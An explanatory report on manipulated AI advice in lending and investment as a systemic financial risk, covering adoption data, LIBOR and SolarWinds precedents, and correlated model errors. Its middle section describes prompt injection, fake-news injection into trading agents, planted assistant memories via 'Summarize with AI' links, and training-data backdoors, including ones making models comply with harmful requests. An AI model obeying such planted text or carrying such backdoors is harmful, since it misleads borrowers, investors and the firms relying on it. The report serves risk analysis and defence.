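# Manipulated AI advice in credit scoring and investment recommendation as a systemic financial risk

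## How does AI reach lending and investment decisions, and what would make a fault in it systemic?

Lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate whether borrowers will repay. Brokers and asset managers use it to research companies and build portfolios, and a few let it make trades. Some savers now take their investment questions directly to chatbots. Many of these systems rely on the same models, data and suppliers. Someone who tampered with one of these shared components could in principle distort many financial decisions at once without breaking into any bank.

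In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, named four ways AI could make the financial system more fragile: dependence on a few outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyber attacks, and models that firms understand or govern badly. The FSB's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) repeats the list. Manipulated advice from a shared system would combine all four, since an attack on one supplier would produce wrong outputs that many firms would act on at the same time.

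### From data to decision

An advisory pipeline is the chain from data, through a model and the software that runs it, to a credit decision, a recommendation or a trade.

When someone applies for a car loan, the lender gathers the application form, a file from a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's borrowing and repayment), and perhaps less traditional data such as the cash flowing through a bank account. A model turns these data into a single number, an estimate of the probability that the applicant will default. Other programs, called serving software, fetch the records, convert them into the form the model needs, run the model and pass on the result. Under the lender's rules, that number leads to approval at some interest rate, refusal, or referral to a human underwriter.

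*Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026) explains that banks lending to businesses in the euro area use a borrower's estimated default probability to decide whether to lend, to set the credit limit and price, and to determine provisions, the money set aside against losses. Banks that use their own internal ratings for regulatory purposes also use the estimate to calculate risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they need. A distorted estimate could therefore cause a bank to misprice the loan and misstate its own safety margin.

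A share recommendation follows the same chain, but much of the data is text: company accounts, news stories, analysts' notes, and transcripts of the calls on which executives discuss results with investors. The model is often a language model. The serving software does more than it does in lending. It searches for relevant documents, adds them to the model's input along with the firm's instructions, and may connect the model to other programs, such as one that looks up a client's holdings. The model produces a summary, a rating such as "buy", or a score for how favourable the news is. An adviser may pass this output to a client, or a portfolio manager may weigh it against other evidence. A trading agent, an AI system that decides on trades and may place them without a person approving each one, may act on it directly.

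The protection the last step gives depends on what the person in it does. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a range of human roles. At one end, people use AI as a tool, or plan and act with it. Further along, AI recommends and a person decides, or AI prepares an action and a person authorises it. At the far end, AI acts continuously within agreed limits while a person monitors the outcomes. A loan officer who knows the borrower may well catch an odd score, but someone who only monitors outcomes would see it afterwards, if at all.

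### Scoring models and language models

The simplest credit-scoring model is a weighted sum. Logistic regression, long a standard method in the industry, multiplies each of the applicant's characteristics by a weight estimated from past loans, adds up the results to get a total s, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

With made-up weights, let s = −4 + 2u + 0.8m, where u is the share of the applicant's credit limit already in use and m is the number of missed payments in the past year. Someone who uses half the limit and has missed no payments gets s = −3, a default probability of about 4.7%. One missed payment raises it to about 10%. A lender that refuses everyone above 8% would approve the first applicant and turn down the second, so one wrong entry in a credit file can reverse the decision.

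Newer scoring methods allow for more complicated patterns. Gradient boosting adds together many small decision trees, and neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums. Once trained, these models still normally take a fixed list of inputs and give the same answer every time they get the same ones. Several banks use them to approve or decline applications, according to the FSB, particularly for credit cards and car loans. They also watch loans already made. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large regional bank's alerts picked out over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. (The case study gives no count of healthy borrowers flagged by mistake.)

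Developers train a large language model, by contrast, on vast quantities of text to predict what comes next, and it builds an answer piece by piece from those predictions. It is the best-known kind of generative AI, which produces new text, images or code. Its input can be any text, including a document written by a stranger, and no credit officer could write out its reasoning as a short formula.

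Lenders mostly use language models for paperwork. A medium-sized commercial bank in the FSB's report built an assistant that extracts figures from small firms' documents and drafts preliminary proposals for the people who approve loans. This cut the time needed to prepare a proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. Extraction accuracy was "over 80%", so staff may still have to correct many figures, and approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. A human still makes the decision, but relies partly on the assistant's account of the borrower. In investment, systematic traders and large asset managers were early to adopt older statistical machine learning, which they used to optimise portfolios and find patterns in data. Investment firms began using language models more recently, as research assistants.

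### Three ways to obtain a model

Many lenders train scoring models on their own loan records. For language models, however, the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) concludes that high costs and a severe shortage of talent often leave firms to choose between using someone else's model and having none.

One option is to run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its learned numbers. The firm can store and adapt a copy on its own machines, and the copy changes only when the firm changes it. The firm then depends much less on a supplier's daily conduct, but every firm that downloads the same file also gets any flaws in it.

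Renting is more common for the strongest models. The firm sends requests to a model on a cloud service and receives answers, but doesn't hold a copy of the model. If the provider replaces or alters a version of the model, its behaviour may change on the same day for every customer using that version.

A firm may also buy a finished product that contains an AI model, such as a credit-scoring service or a research assistant for traders. The product's vendor may rent the model from an AI company, which rents its computers from a cloud provider. Regulators call these more distant suppliers nth parties. Two banks that buy from rival vendors can therefore depend on the same model without either having chosen it.

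A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53% (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the systems they bought, against 77% for those they built, and 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the vendor. Three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships, though a shared data centre is a weaker link than a shared model, because banks that rent computers from the same company can run entirely different software on them.

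### How much firms use AI, and for what

Adoption figures depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The European Banking Authority's *Nearly all EU banks use AI, tokenisation is gaining momentum* (2026) reports that 99% of banks in the EU and the wider European Economic Area use AI, 26 percentage points more than in 2023. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms in a survey by British regulators used AI, up from 75% in 2024. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 that put adoption at only 21% among financial and real-estate firms. Part of the gap is probably due to firm size, since larger firms across the British economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Use was also uneven among the regulators' respondents, almost half of which reported ten or fewer AI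 systems, while ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported.

A firm's use of AI doesn't show that AI influences its lending or investment decisions, because the firm may only be using it to summarise meetings. In October 2025 the FSB said that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously, "with apparently limited use for critical functions and critical operations so far", but it was repeating a judgement from its 2024 report.

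In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board found that adoption had sped up since 2024 but that banks remained more cautious about core financial decisions, and it saw little evidence of generative AI trading with full autonomy. In the British survey, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. In a separate survey, 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades, a figure that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited in a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs,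 Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

However, the FSB's phrase looks dated as a description of how close generative AI has come to those decisions. Generative systems made up 56% of AI systems in the 2026 British survey. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of use cases. The categories differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. Over the same two years, the share of systems that firms rated highly material fell from 16% to about 7%, but the number of such systems rose. The total number of systems therefore more than doubled, and most of the growth was in less important work. None of these figures directly measures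 generative AI in critical functions. Such a measure would probably be hard to construct, because a bank using the loan-approval assistant could truthfully report that a human approves every loan even if a language model writes most of what that human reads.

### Systemic risk and market integrity

Systemic risk is the risk of failures widespread enough to impair the normal working of the financial system. When the system works normally, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), households and businesses can make payments, borrow, save, invest and insure themselves. One bank's bad loans are that bank's problem, but if many lenders cut off sound borrowers in the same month, the harm is systemic, even if every lender stays solvent. Mills similarly argues that regulators usually look at systemic risk in terms of financial stability and confidence, whereas shared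 AI creates a broader problem.

Market integrity means that deception and abuse do not distort prices or access to markets. It can fail on a small scale without disrupting the wider financial system. If a fraudster plants false news about a tiny company and AI tools recommend its shares, the news distorts the price and buyers lose money, but payments such as salaries still go through. Conversely, an honest mistake in a widely used credit model could severely restrict lending across a country without any deception.

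Integrity risk, which concerns the technology rather than the market, is the risk that a system keeps working but its outputs have been altered. Availability risk is the risk that it stops working. Europe experienced a loss of availability in June 2026, when a US export-control directive covering two advanced AI models led their provider to suspend access. Users knew at once that something was wrong. One model came back weeks later, and the other remained restricted to organisations vetted by the US administration. A firm can prepare for such a cut-off with a second supplier or a manual procedure, because it will know when to use them. An altered output looks like any other, so nothing prompts the firm to switch to the backup.

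The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) is a past example of a corrupted input shared across finance. Each working day, every bank on a panel of large banks submitted an estimate of the interest rate it would have to pay to borrow from other banks. For the dollar rate, when the panel had sixteen members, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the remaining eight. Lenders and traders used the resulting rate in mortgages, company loans and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another price or rate). The Wheatley Review, which the UK government commissioned in 2012, put the face value of those contracts at $300 trillion or more.

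At Barclays and several other banks, traders who stood to gain from a higher or lower rate asked the colleagues responsible for the estimates to adjust them. During the financial crisis, Barclays also submitted low estimates to avoid looking short of funds. In June 2012 it agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million.

The published rate was an average of eight banks' answers, so a single bank had little influence over it. If one bank's answer moved by 0.8 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) and stayed within the range that counted, the published rate moved by 0.1 basis points. The distortion on each contract was small, but the manipulation's reach was enormous, and 0.1 basis points on $1 trillion of contracts comes to $10 million a year. The manipulation severely damaged market integrity but did not itself stop people borrowing or paying.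 The rate still appeared on time every morning and the contracts settled, so this was almost purely an integrity risk.

### What the risk needs

Manipulated AI advice can become a systemic problem only if three conditions hold at once. Many institutions must have a shared dependency, such as a model, dataset, news feed or supplier. Someone must be able to alter that dependency, or what flows through it, without its users noticing. And its output must direct enough money or credit for the combined errors to affect the whole financial system.

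The danger is smaller and more familiar if any one of three conditions is missing: many firms depend on the same system, someone can alter its outputs, and firms act on those outputs. If a shared cloud provider can fail but nobody can alter its customers' outputs, the problem is one of availability. If a poisoned model is confined to one lender, that lender bears the loss. If a widely used research tool produces nonsense but every portfolio manager ignores it, its users only lose some time.

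LIBOR met the first two conditions outright. It also met the third, because contracts named the rate, so a change in it moved money without anyone making a further decision. Most AI advice does not take effect automatically, since a bank can overrule a score and an investor can disregard a recommendation. The adoption surveys count firms and systems, so it is difficult to tell from them whether this happens often enough. Systemic risk depends most on how much lending and investment changes when an output changes, and supervisors do not yet have a good measure of that amount.

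## At which points can AI advice be manipulated, and how many institutions does each point reach?

An attacker can alter AI advice at five main points: the public text models read, the data vendors and tools that feed them, the memory some assistants keep about users, the data developers use to train models, and the supplier's model or serving software. They differ in how much access the attacker needs, how many institutions one successful attack could reach, and what trace it leaves.

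Attackers can reach several of these points without breaking into a system. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, describes seventeen kinds of attack and notes that attackers in finance often use channels legitimately open to them. For example, a company that wants a loan is entitled to send the bank its accounts.

The table lists the points of manipulation from the outermost to the innermost. The entries on reach are inferred from how the systems connect, and each gives an upper limit on how many institutions one successful manipulation could affect.

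| Point | Access the attacker needs | Institutions one success could reach | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Ability to publish something | Every firm whose system reads the text, though each may check it | The text itself, unless the attacker deletes it |
| Data vendor or tool | Entry to the vendor's systems, or a way to feed it false data | Every client that takes the feed | Disagreement with other vendors, and the vendor's own records |
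| Stored memory | One click by a user, or a document that the assistant reads | Usually one user | The link and the saved note |
| Training data | Ability to publish documents that a developer later collects | Every user of the finished model | Documents buried in a huge dataset, and few signs in ordinary tests |
| Supplier's model or serving software | Stolen keys, an insider, or a way in through another supplier | Every client that uses the altered version | Changed code and logs, mostly at the supplier |

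### Public text

Almost anyone can publish some of the text that a language model reads when it researches a share. One way to exploit this is information injection, which means placing false evidence, such as an invented news item, where an AI system will read it. Researchers have tried this on trading agents, using fake news. The other is prompt injection, which means placing or hiding text in a model's input that is meant to give it new instructions, such as to describe a company favourably whatever its accounts show.

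The UK government's guidance note *AI Insights* (2026) warns that attackers can embed instructions in email attachments, including images, and that both internal systems and public chatbots are vulnerable. A bank's AI research assistant reads documents written by outsiders, even if only staff can use it.

Scoring models don't follow instructions, so an attacker has to change the figures they receive. Zeng and colleagues cite research in which small adjustments to a company's reported accounts, all consistent with accounting rules, reversed a model's prediction. Such a change affects only decisions about that company, but it reaches every lender that reads the accounts.

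One planted article could reach thousands of systems, but each may reject it. The search software may rank an unknown website low, the firm may only accept licensed news, or an analyst may call the company the article is about. That company can also deny the story publicly. The attacker may delete the article, but a firm that records what its model read will still have a copy.

### Data vendors and tools

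Models receive prices, company accounts, news and credit files that data vendors sell. They also receive data through tools, the programs they call to look things up. To falsify this data, an attacker usually has to break into the vendor, recruit an employee or tamper with the connection.

A false figure from a data vendor carries the vendor's authority. An AI research assistant can compare a suspicious article with other articles, but it will normally accept a price from the firm's own feed. Similarly, the credit file may be a scoring model's only evidence about missed payments. Researchers have tested a similar problem by manipulating the data that tools return during advice conversations.

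Manipulating the inputs to AI advice can be easier than breaking into the system that produces it. The banks that manipulated LIBOR did so through the inputs they supplied to the organisation that calculated it. A vendor that scores web articles for how favourable they are to a company has a similar weakness. A planted article would change the score, and the vendor's clients might see only the score.

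It is hard to estimate how many institutions manipulated data could reach. Three national credit bureaus supply most lenders in the United States, so the upper limit for credit data is high. There seems to be no public count of how many institutions depend on each news or market data feed. A firm that buys from two vendors can spot discrepancies in their data, unless both vendors bought it from the same source.

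### Planted memories

Several AI assistants keep notes about their users between conversations, such as a preferred writing style or project details. If someone else adds a note, it can affect answers weeks later.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. A reader who clicked the button was expecting a summary. The link also carried a request that the assistant remember the company as a trusted source, or recommend it first. Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers identified 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance. One financial blog wanted assistants to remember it as the go-to source on cryptocurrency and finance. Every case involved a real company, and none came from hackers or scammers. (The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft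 Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in an incident database, wrongly puts the number of companies at over 50.)

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many recommendations they changed. The attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time, as developers added protections. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It gives a hypothetical example of financial harm, in which a business owner's assistant plays down the risks of cryptocurrency and recommends investing all the firm's reserves.

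One click normally affects one person's assistant. A popular website could collect many clicks, and a financial adviser with an altered assistant might pass its suggestions on to a hundred clients, but either would still reach far fewer people than a bank has customers. The manipulation also leaves unusually clear evidence. Security staff can search emails for the links, and users can usually view and delete the saved notes, although users who suspect nothing have little reason to look.

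A planted memory can also make user posts on a website more dangerous. Many of the websites in Microsoft's sample had comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has stored a site as authoritative may give extra weight to whatever a stranger posts there.

### Where marketing ends

Companies have long used search engine optimisation (SEO), adjusting their web pages to rank higher in search results. Sellers of ready-made tools for the "Summarize with AI" buttons present them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Microsoft instead compares the practice to SEO poisoning, which manipulates search results, and to adware, which puts unwanted advertising on people's devices. CSO Online's *Companies are using 'Summarize with AI' to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) calls it "currently legal but extremely sneaky". It may not always be legal when used to promote investments, since many countries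 regulate how firms advertise them.

Some cases are easy to classify. A fund manager that publishes accurate, readable pages about its fees, hoping chatbots will quote them, is marketing. Someone who invents a takeover bid to sell shares at an inflated price is manipulating the market, whether people or machines believe the story.

The disputed case is a real company promoting a real product through a concealed instruction. Defenders of the practice could argue that the user chose to click, that "trusted source" is ordinary advertising language, and that anyone can delete the note. But the user asked for a summary and did not agree to a lasting preference. Concealment therefore seems a better test than motive, because people can discount an advertisement they recognize, and here the assistant later presents the promotion as its own recommendation.

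Manipulated AI advice poses a greater systemic risk when the distortions point the same way. If thirty companies each manipulate it to promote themselves, their effects will partly cancel out. But an attacker who wants to move a price or cut off a group of borrowers from credit would push every system in the same direction.

### Training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, so an attacker can publish documents and wait for a developer to collect them. This is called data poisoning. Earlier research generally assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models almost impossible to poison.

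Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger was a certain phrase and the behaviour was producing gibberish.

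A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so their share of the largest models' training data was

250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Gibberish is very different from altered advice, however, and anyone who saw it would know something was wrong. The researchers also trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and to comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. They left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. An earlier experiment they cite, by Wan and colleagues in 2023, is more relevant to finance. It found that about 100 poisoned examples, added in a later stage of training, could make an older model treat chosen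 words or phrases as negative. If the phrase were a company's name, the model's output might resemble the work of an analyst biased against that company.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that developers give models before release. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their results show that very few documents can plant a hidden behaviour, but not that anyone could use this method to corrupt a released model's investment advice.

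To poison a credit-scoring model that a lender trained on its own records, an attacker needs access to those records, and the attack reaches only that lender. Federated learning is an exception, because several banks train a joint model by sharing changes to the model while each keeps its customers' records to itself. Zeng and colleagues describe experiments in which a corrupted participant plants hidden rules for credit approval or fraud screening in the joint model, which every member would then use.

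Data poisoning is hard to trace because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests. The poisoned documents remain in the training set, but the developer has to know what to look for to find them among billions of others.

### Suppliers

The best-known precedent for one supplier exposing thousands of clients is the SolarWinds attack, which did not involve AI. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that organisations used to monitor their computer networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's networks as early as January 2019. From February 2020 it planted code in Orion's software updates, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent to its customers. The code stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation. A cybersecurity firm found the first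 evidence of the campaign in November 2020, months after the tampered updates had gone out.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update, but that the attackers compromised fewer than 100. The attackers mainly wanted to steal information, and they chose the targets with the most valuable information. Code that altered credit scores or recommendations might not need separate work on each victim, so it could affect a much larger share of the clients it reached, though this is an inference from an operation with a different purpose.

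The New York State Department of Financial Services (2021), in *Report on the SolarWinds Cyber Espionage Attack*, counted 36 regulated firms whose SolarWinds Orion software contained the planted code. None reported that the attackers had exploited it, and all 36 disconnected or repaired the software within six days of the public warning. Some regulated firms had not classed SolarWinds as a critical vendor, even though Orion had privileged access to their networks.

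The department also found that slow updating may have protected some firms. Another 52 firms had versions of Orion with a different flaw but without the planted code, and 16 of these had not updated since 2019. Prompt updating is normally good practice, but the updates released between March and June 2020 contained the planted code. Updates from August and October would have removed it, but the 36 firms had not installed them.

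LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect their software to more than 100 language models, is closer to AI advice. A firm's requests to a model and the model's answers both pass through it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), a post by the project, confirms that LiteLLM's own release system published a tampered version on October 21, 2026. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tampered version stayed on the main public download site for about two hours and that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of organisations is probably much smaller. The attacker used a key that LiteLLM had accidentally exposed in May. The company had removed the file containing the key but never cancelled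 the key itself.

LiteLLM had already suffered a similar attack in March, when attackers tampered with another company's security scanner that LiteLLM's build system installed automatically. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for only 40 minutes. The headline figure comes from the security firm CloudSEK's reconstruction of who was exposed, not from a count of confirmed victims.

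Both attacks were designed to steal passwords and access keys, and neither report mentions altered answers. But an attacker who controlled a gateway could in principle change the answers from any model reached through it. A bank that pays for two rival models, so that one can replace the other, might still send all its requests through the same gateway.

*Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls tampering at the serving stage a systemic infrastructure risk. Its experiments measured how often favourable wording appeared in the output, but not whether any rating changed.

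### Reach against access

Public text is easy to plant, but each reader may check it. A supplier is harder to enter, but it reaches every client, and the clients have less reason to be suspicious. A rough calculation shows why this matters for systemic risk:

expected number of firms misled = p × N × q

Here p is the chance that the attacker gets in, N is the number of firms within reach, and q is the share of those firms that act on the altered output without catching it. As a made-up example, suppose that a planted article and an attack through a supplier can each reach 1,000 firms. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.01 for the article, and p is 0.01 and q is 0.9 for the supplier, both attacks mislead nine firms on average.

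The article and the attack on the supplier mislead a similar number of firms on average. The article usually misleads about ten firms, while the attack on the supplier fails 99 times in 100 but misleads 900 firms at once when it succeeds. Only that outcome could plausibly be systemic, so a supervisor who looked at average losses would underrate the risk from the supplier.

The documented cases suggest that suppliers may be easier to enter than this example assumes. The SolarWinds operation took a state intelligence service more than a year, but the October attack on LiteLLM began with a forgotten key. Poisoned training data doesn't fit the trade-off well either, because it combines easy access with wide reach. However, the attacker can't choose when a developer will collect the documents, and filters or later training may remove the effect. The method is therefore a poor choice for someone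 who wants to profit from a trade next week, though it might suit a saboteur who can wait.

The low value of q for public text depends on firms using different methods to check what they read. If most of them use the same model to read articles and assess their credibility, a false story that passes the check at one firm will probably pass at many others. A page that costs almost nothing to publish could then reach nearly as many firms as a compromised supplier.

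## Why might many institutions be wrong at the same time?

In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several systems fail at once. With AI advice, that cause can be a supplier that many firms use, a similarity between models from different suppliers, or information that reaches all the models.

In the simplest case, the institutions share a supplier. If lenders rent the same scoring service, they all receive any faulty version at the same time. This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same or very similar algorithms.

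Developers train language models on much of the same public text, using similar designs and similar methods of refining the answers. Models from rival companies may therefore have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases and in the same direction, so moving half the lenders to a rival service may not halve the problem.

Models built in different ways can still make the same mistake if they use the same data. A weighted sum and a neural network will probably both overestimate a borrower's risk if the credit file wrongly records a missed payment. Gaps in past data can have the same effect. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a small group of qualified people who are missing from a training sample by chance. Suppose seasonal workers with sound finances make up one in a thousand loan applicants. A sample of 1,000 past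 loans has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and five lenders that train on that sample may then all refuse such workers. If each lender had its own independent sample of 1,000, the chance that all five samples lacked them would be 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%.

One pooled sample of 5,000 would do equally well, so the lenders need more independent data rather than more models. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method of training several models on one dataset removes this need. Retraining can help when the error comes from random choices during training, because a second run may make errors on different people.

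### What averaging removes

A market price is loosely like an average of many investors' opinions, and total lending is the sum of many lenders' decisions. Individual mistakes can cancel out, so the effect on the whole system depends on how much error remains.

Suppose that N systems estimate the same quantity, such as the fair value of a share. Their errors are zero on average, and each has variance s², the average squared error. The correlation between two systems' errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step, and r is its average over all pairs. Squaring the average error gives N terms in which an error multiplies itself and N(N − 1) terms in which it multiplies another system's error. The variance of the average error is therefore

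(1/N²) × [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The first part of the result shrinks as the number of systems, N, grows, but the second part, r·s², stays the same because it does not depend on N.

If each system's error has variance s² = 1 and the correlation between any two errors is r = 0.3, the variance of the average error is 0.07 + 0.3 = 0.37 for ten systems and about 0.30 for a thousand. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.1 and 0.001. The extra 990 systems hardly reduce the variance, and averaging all thousand reduces it only as much as averaging about 3.3 independent systems would.

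Deliberate manipulation differs because it pushes errors in a chosen direction. If an attacker adds a bias b to a share q of equally weighted systems, the average moves by

(qN × b)/N = q·b

Here N cancels out, so a bias of 0.5 in 40% of the systems moves the average by 0.2 whether there are ten systems or a thousand. Adding systems reduces this shift only if the new ones avoid the altered component, and so lower q. Real systems direct very different amounts of money, so q should be the share of money directed by systems with the altered component rather than the share of systems.

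Correlated errors could also help hide an attack. The average of a thousand independent systems would typically be off by about 0.03, so a shift of 0.2 would stand out to anyone who could later compare the estimates with the truth. If the systems' errors were correlated at r = 0.3, the average would typically be off by about 0.55, and the same shift would look like ordinary error.

### How alike are models from different companies?

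Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the size of r in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the data from Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

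Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 12.7%.

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would tend to agree on them more often than if they picked at random. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than a comparison with random picking. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer was associated with an agreement rate 6.6 percentage points higher, and sharing a basic architecture with a rate 7.6 points higher. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. A bank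 that wants a backup will naturally buy the two best models from two companies, but this may be a poor way to get independent errors. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking them.

The r in the formula is the correlation between models' errors, which an agreement rate doesn't measure. The résumé ratings give a closer estimate, because Kim and colleagues correlated the gaps between each model's ratings and human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. At that level, a thousand systems would be equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. The true correlation is probably lower, because any quirk in the human ratings counts as an error for every model.

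*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) finds that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not reliably identify which model was right.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other, while most of the weaker models had correlations of about 0.90. This suggests that progress doesn't necessarily make models fail alike. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical study of markets for expert services, assumes that as AI improves, errors unique to one model disappear faster than errors that models share. That assumption is plausible,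 but the measurements don't show whether it is true.

### Have AI's errors passed into human forecasts?

Correlated errors in models do little harm if people don't act on them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, to test whether models' errors are correlated and whether that correlation passes to humans.

Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, though the formula above gives about 1.2.

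This correlation probably exaggerates how far the models share faults. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. If an event with a true probability of 10% happens, every forecaster who correctly said 10% has an error of −0.9. Even forecasters who always gave the true probability would have highly correlated errors, because none of them can predict chance outcomes. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from an earlier study, and the comparison is fair only if that study used similar questions.

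To test whether the errors had spread, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but the models were often right, so this could have happened because the crowd was learning the truth. After Spiro adjusted for this, a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of about 0.2 points towards the models, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

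The result is only weak evidence that the errors did not spread. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. It also compared the crowd in early 2023 with models that came out later, so the forecasters could not have consulted the systems whose errors Spiro measured. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. They therefore had little reason to copy an AI, unlike a saver who asks a chatbot about pensions.

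Spiro also compared the crowd's biases with the models' biases across five topics. Before ChatGPT, the two had a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the resemblance disappeared, though five topics are too few to show much. If the early figure is right, the models learned mistakes that people were already making. AI advice would then be more likely to reinforce investors' existing errors than to introduce new ones.

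### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators make independent errors. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

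If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human evaluator, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator. When the firm chooses second, it can take its evaluator's first choice rather than the second name on an algorithmic list that may be wrong.

As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it eventually reaches a point where the firm, facing a rival that uses the algorithm, does equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. But the firm would do better with a human evaluator if the rival used one too, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain by giving up the algorithm together.

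If the algorithm improves very slightly beyond that point, each firm prefers to use it whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had used human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

The proof requires that a firm choosing second benefit both from an independent ranking and from having a less accurate rival. Many standard models of ranking errors meet these conditions, but some don't, and in a few cases a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking. The losses in the worked examples are also small. In one, the shared algorithm lowers the firms' total benefit by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552.

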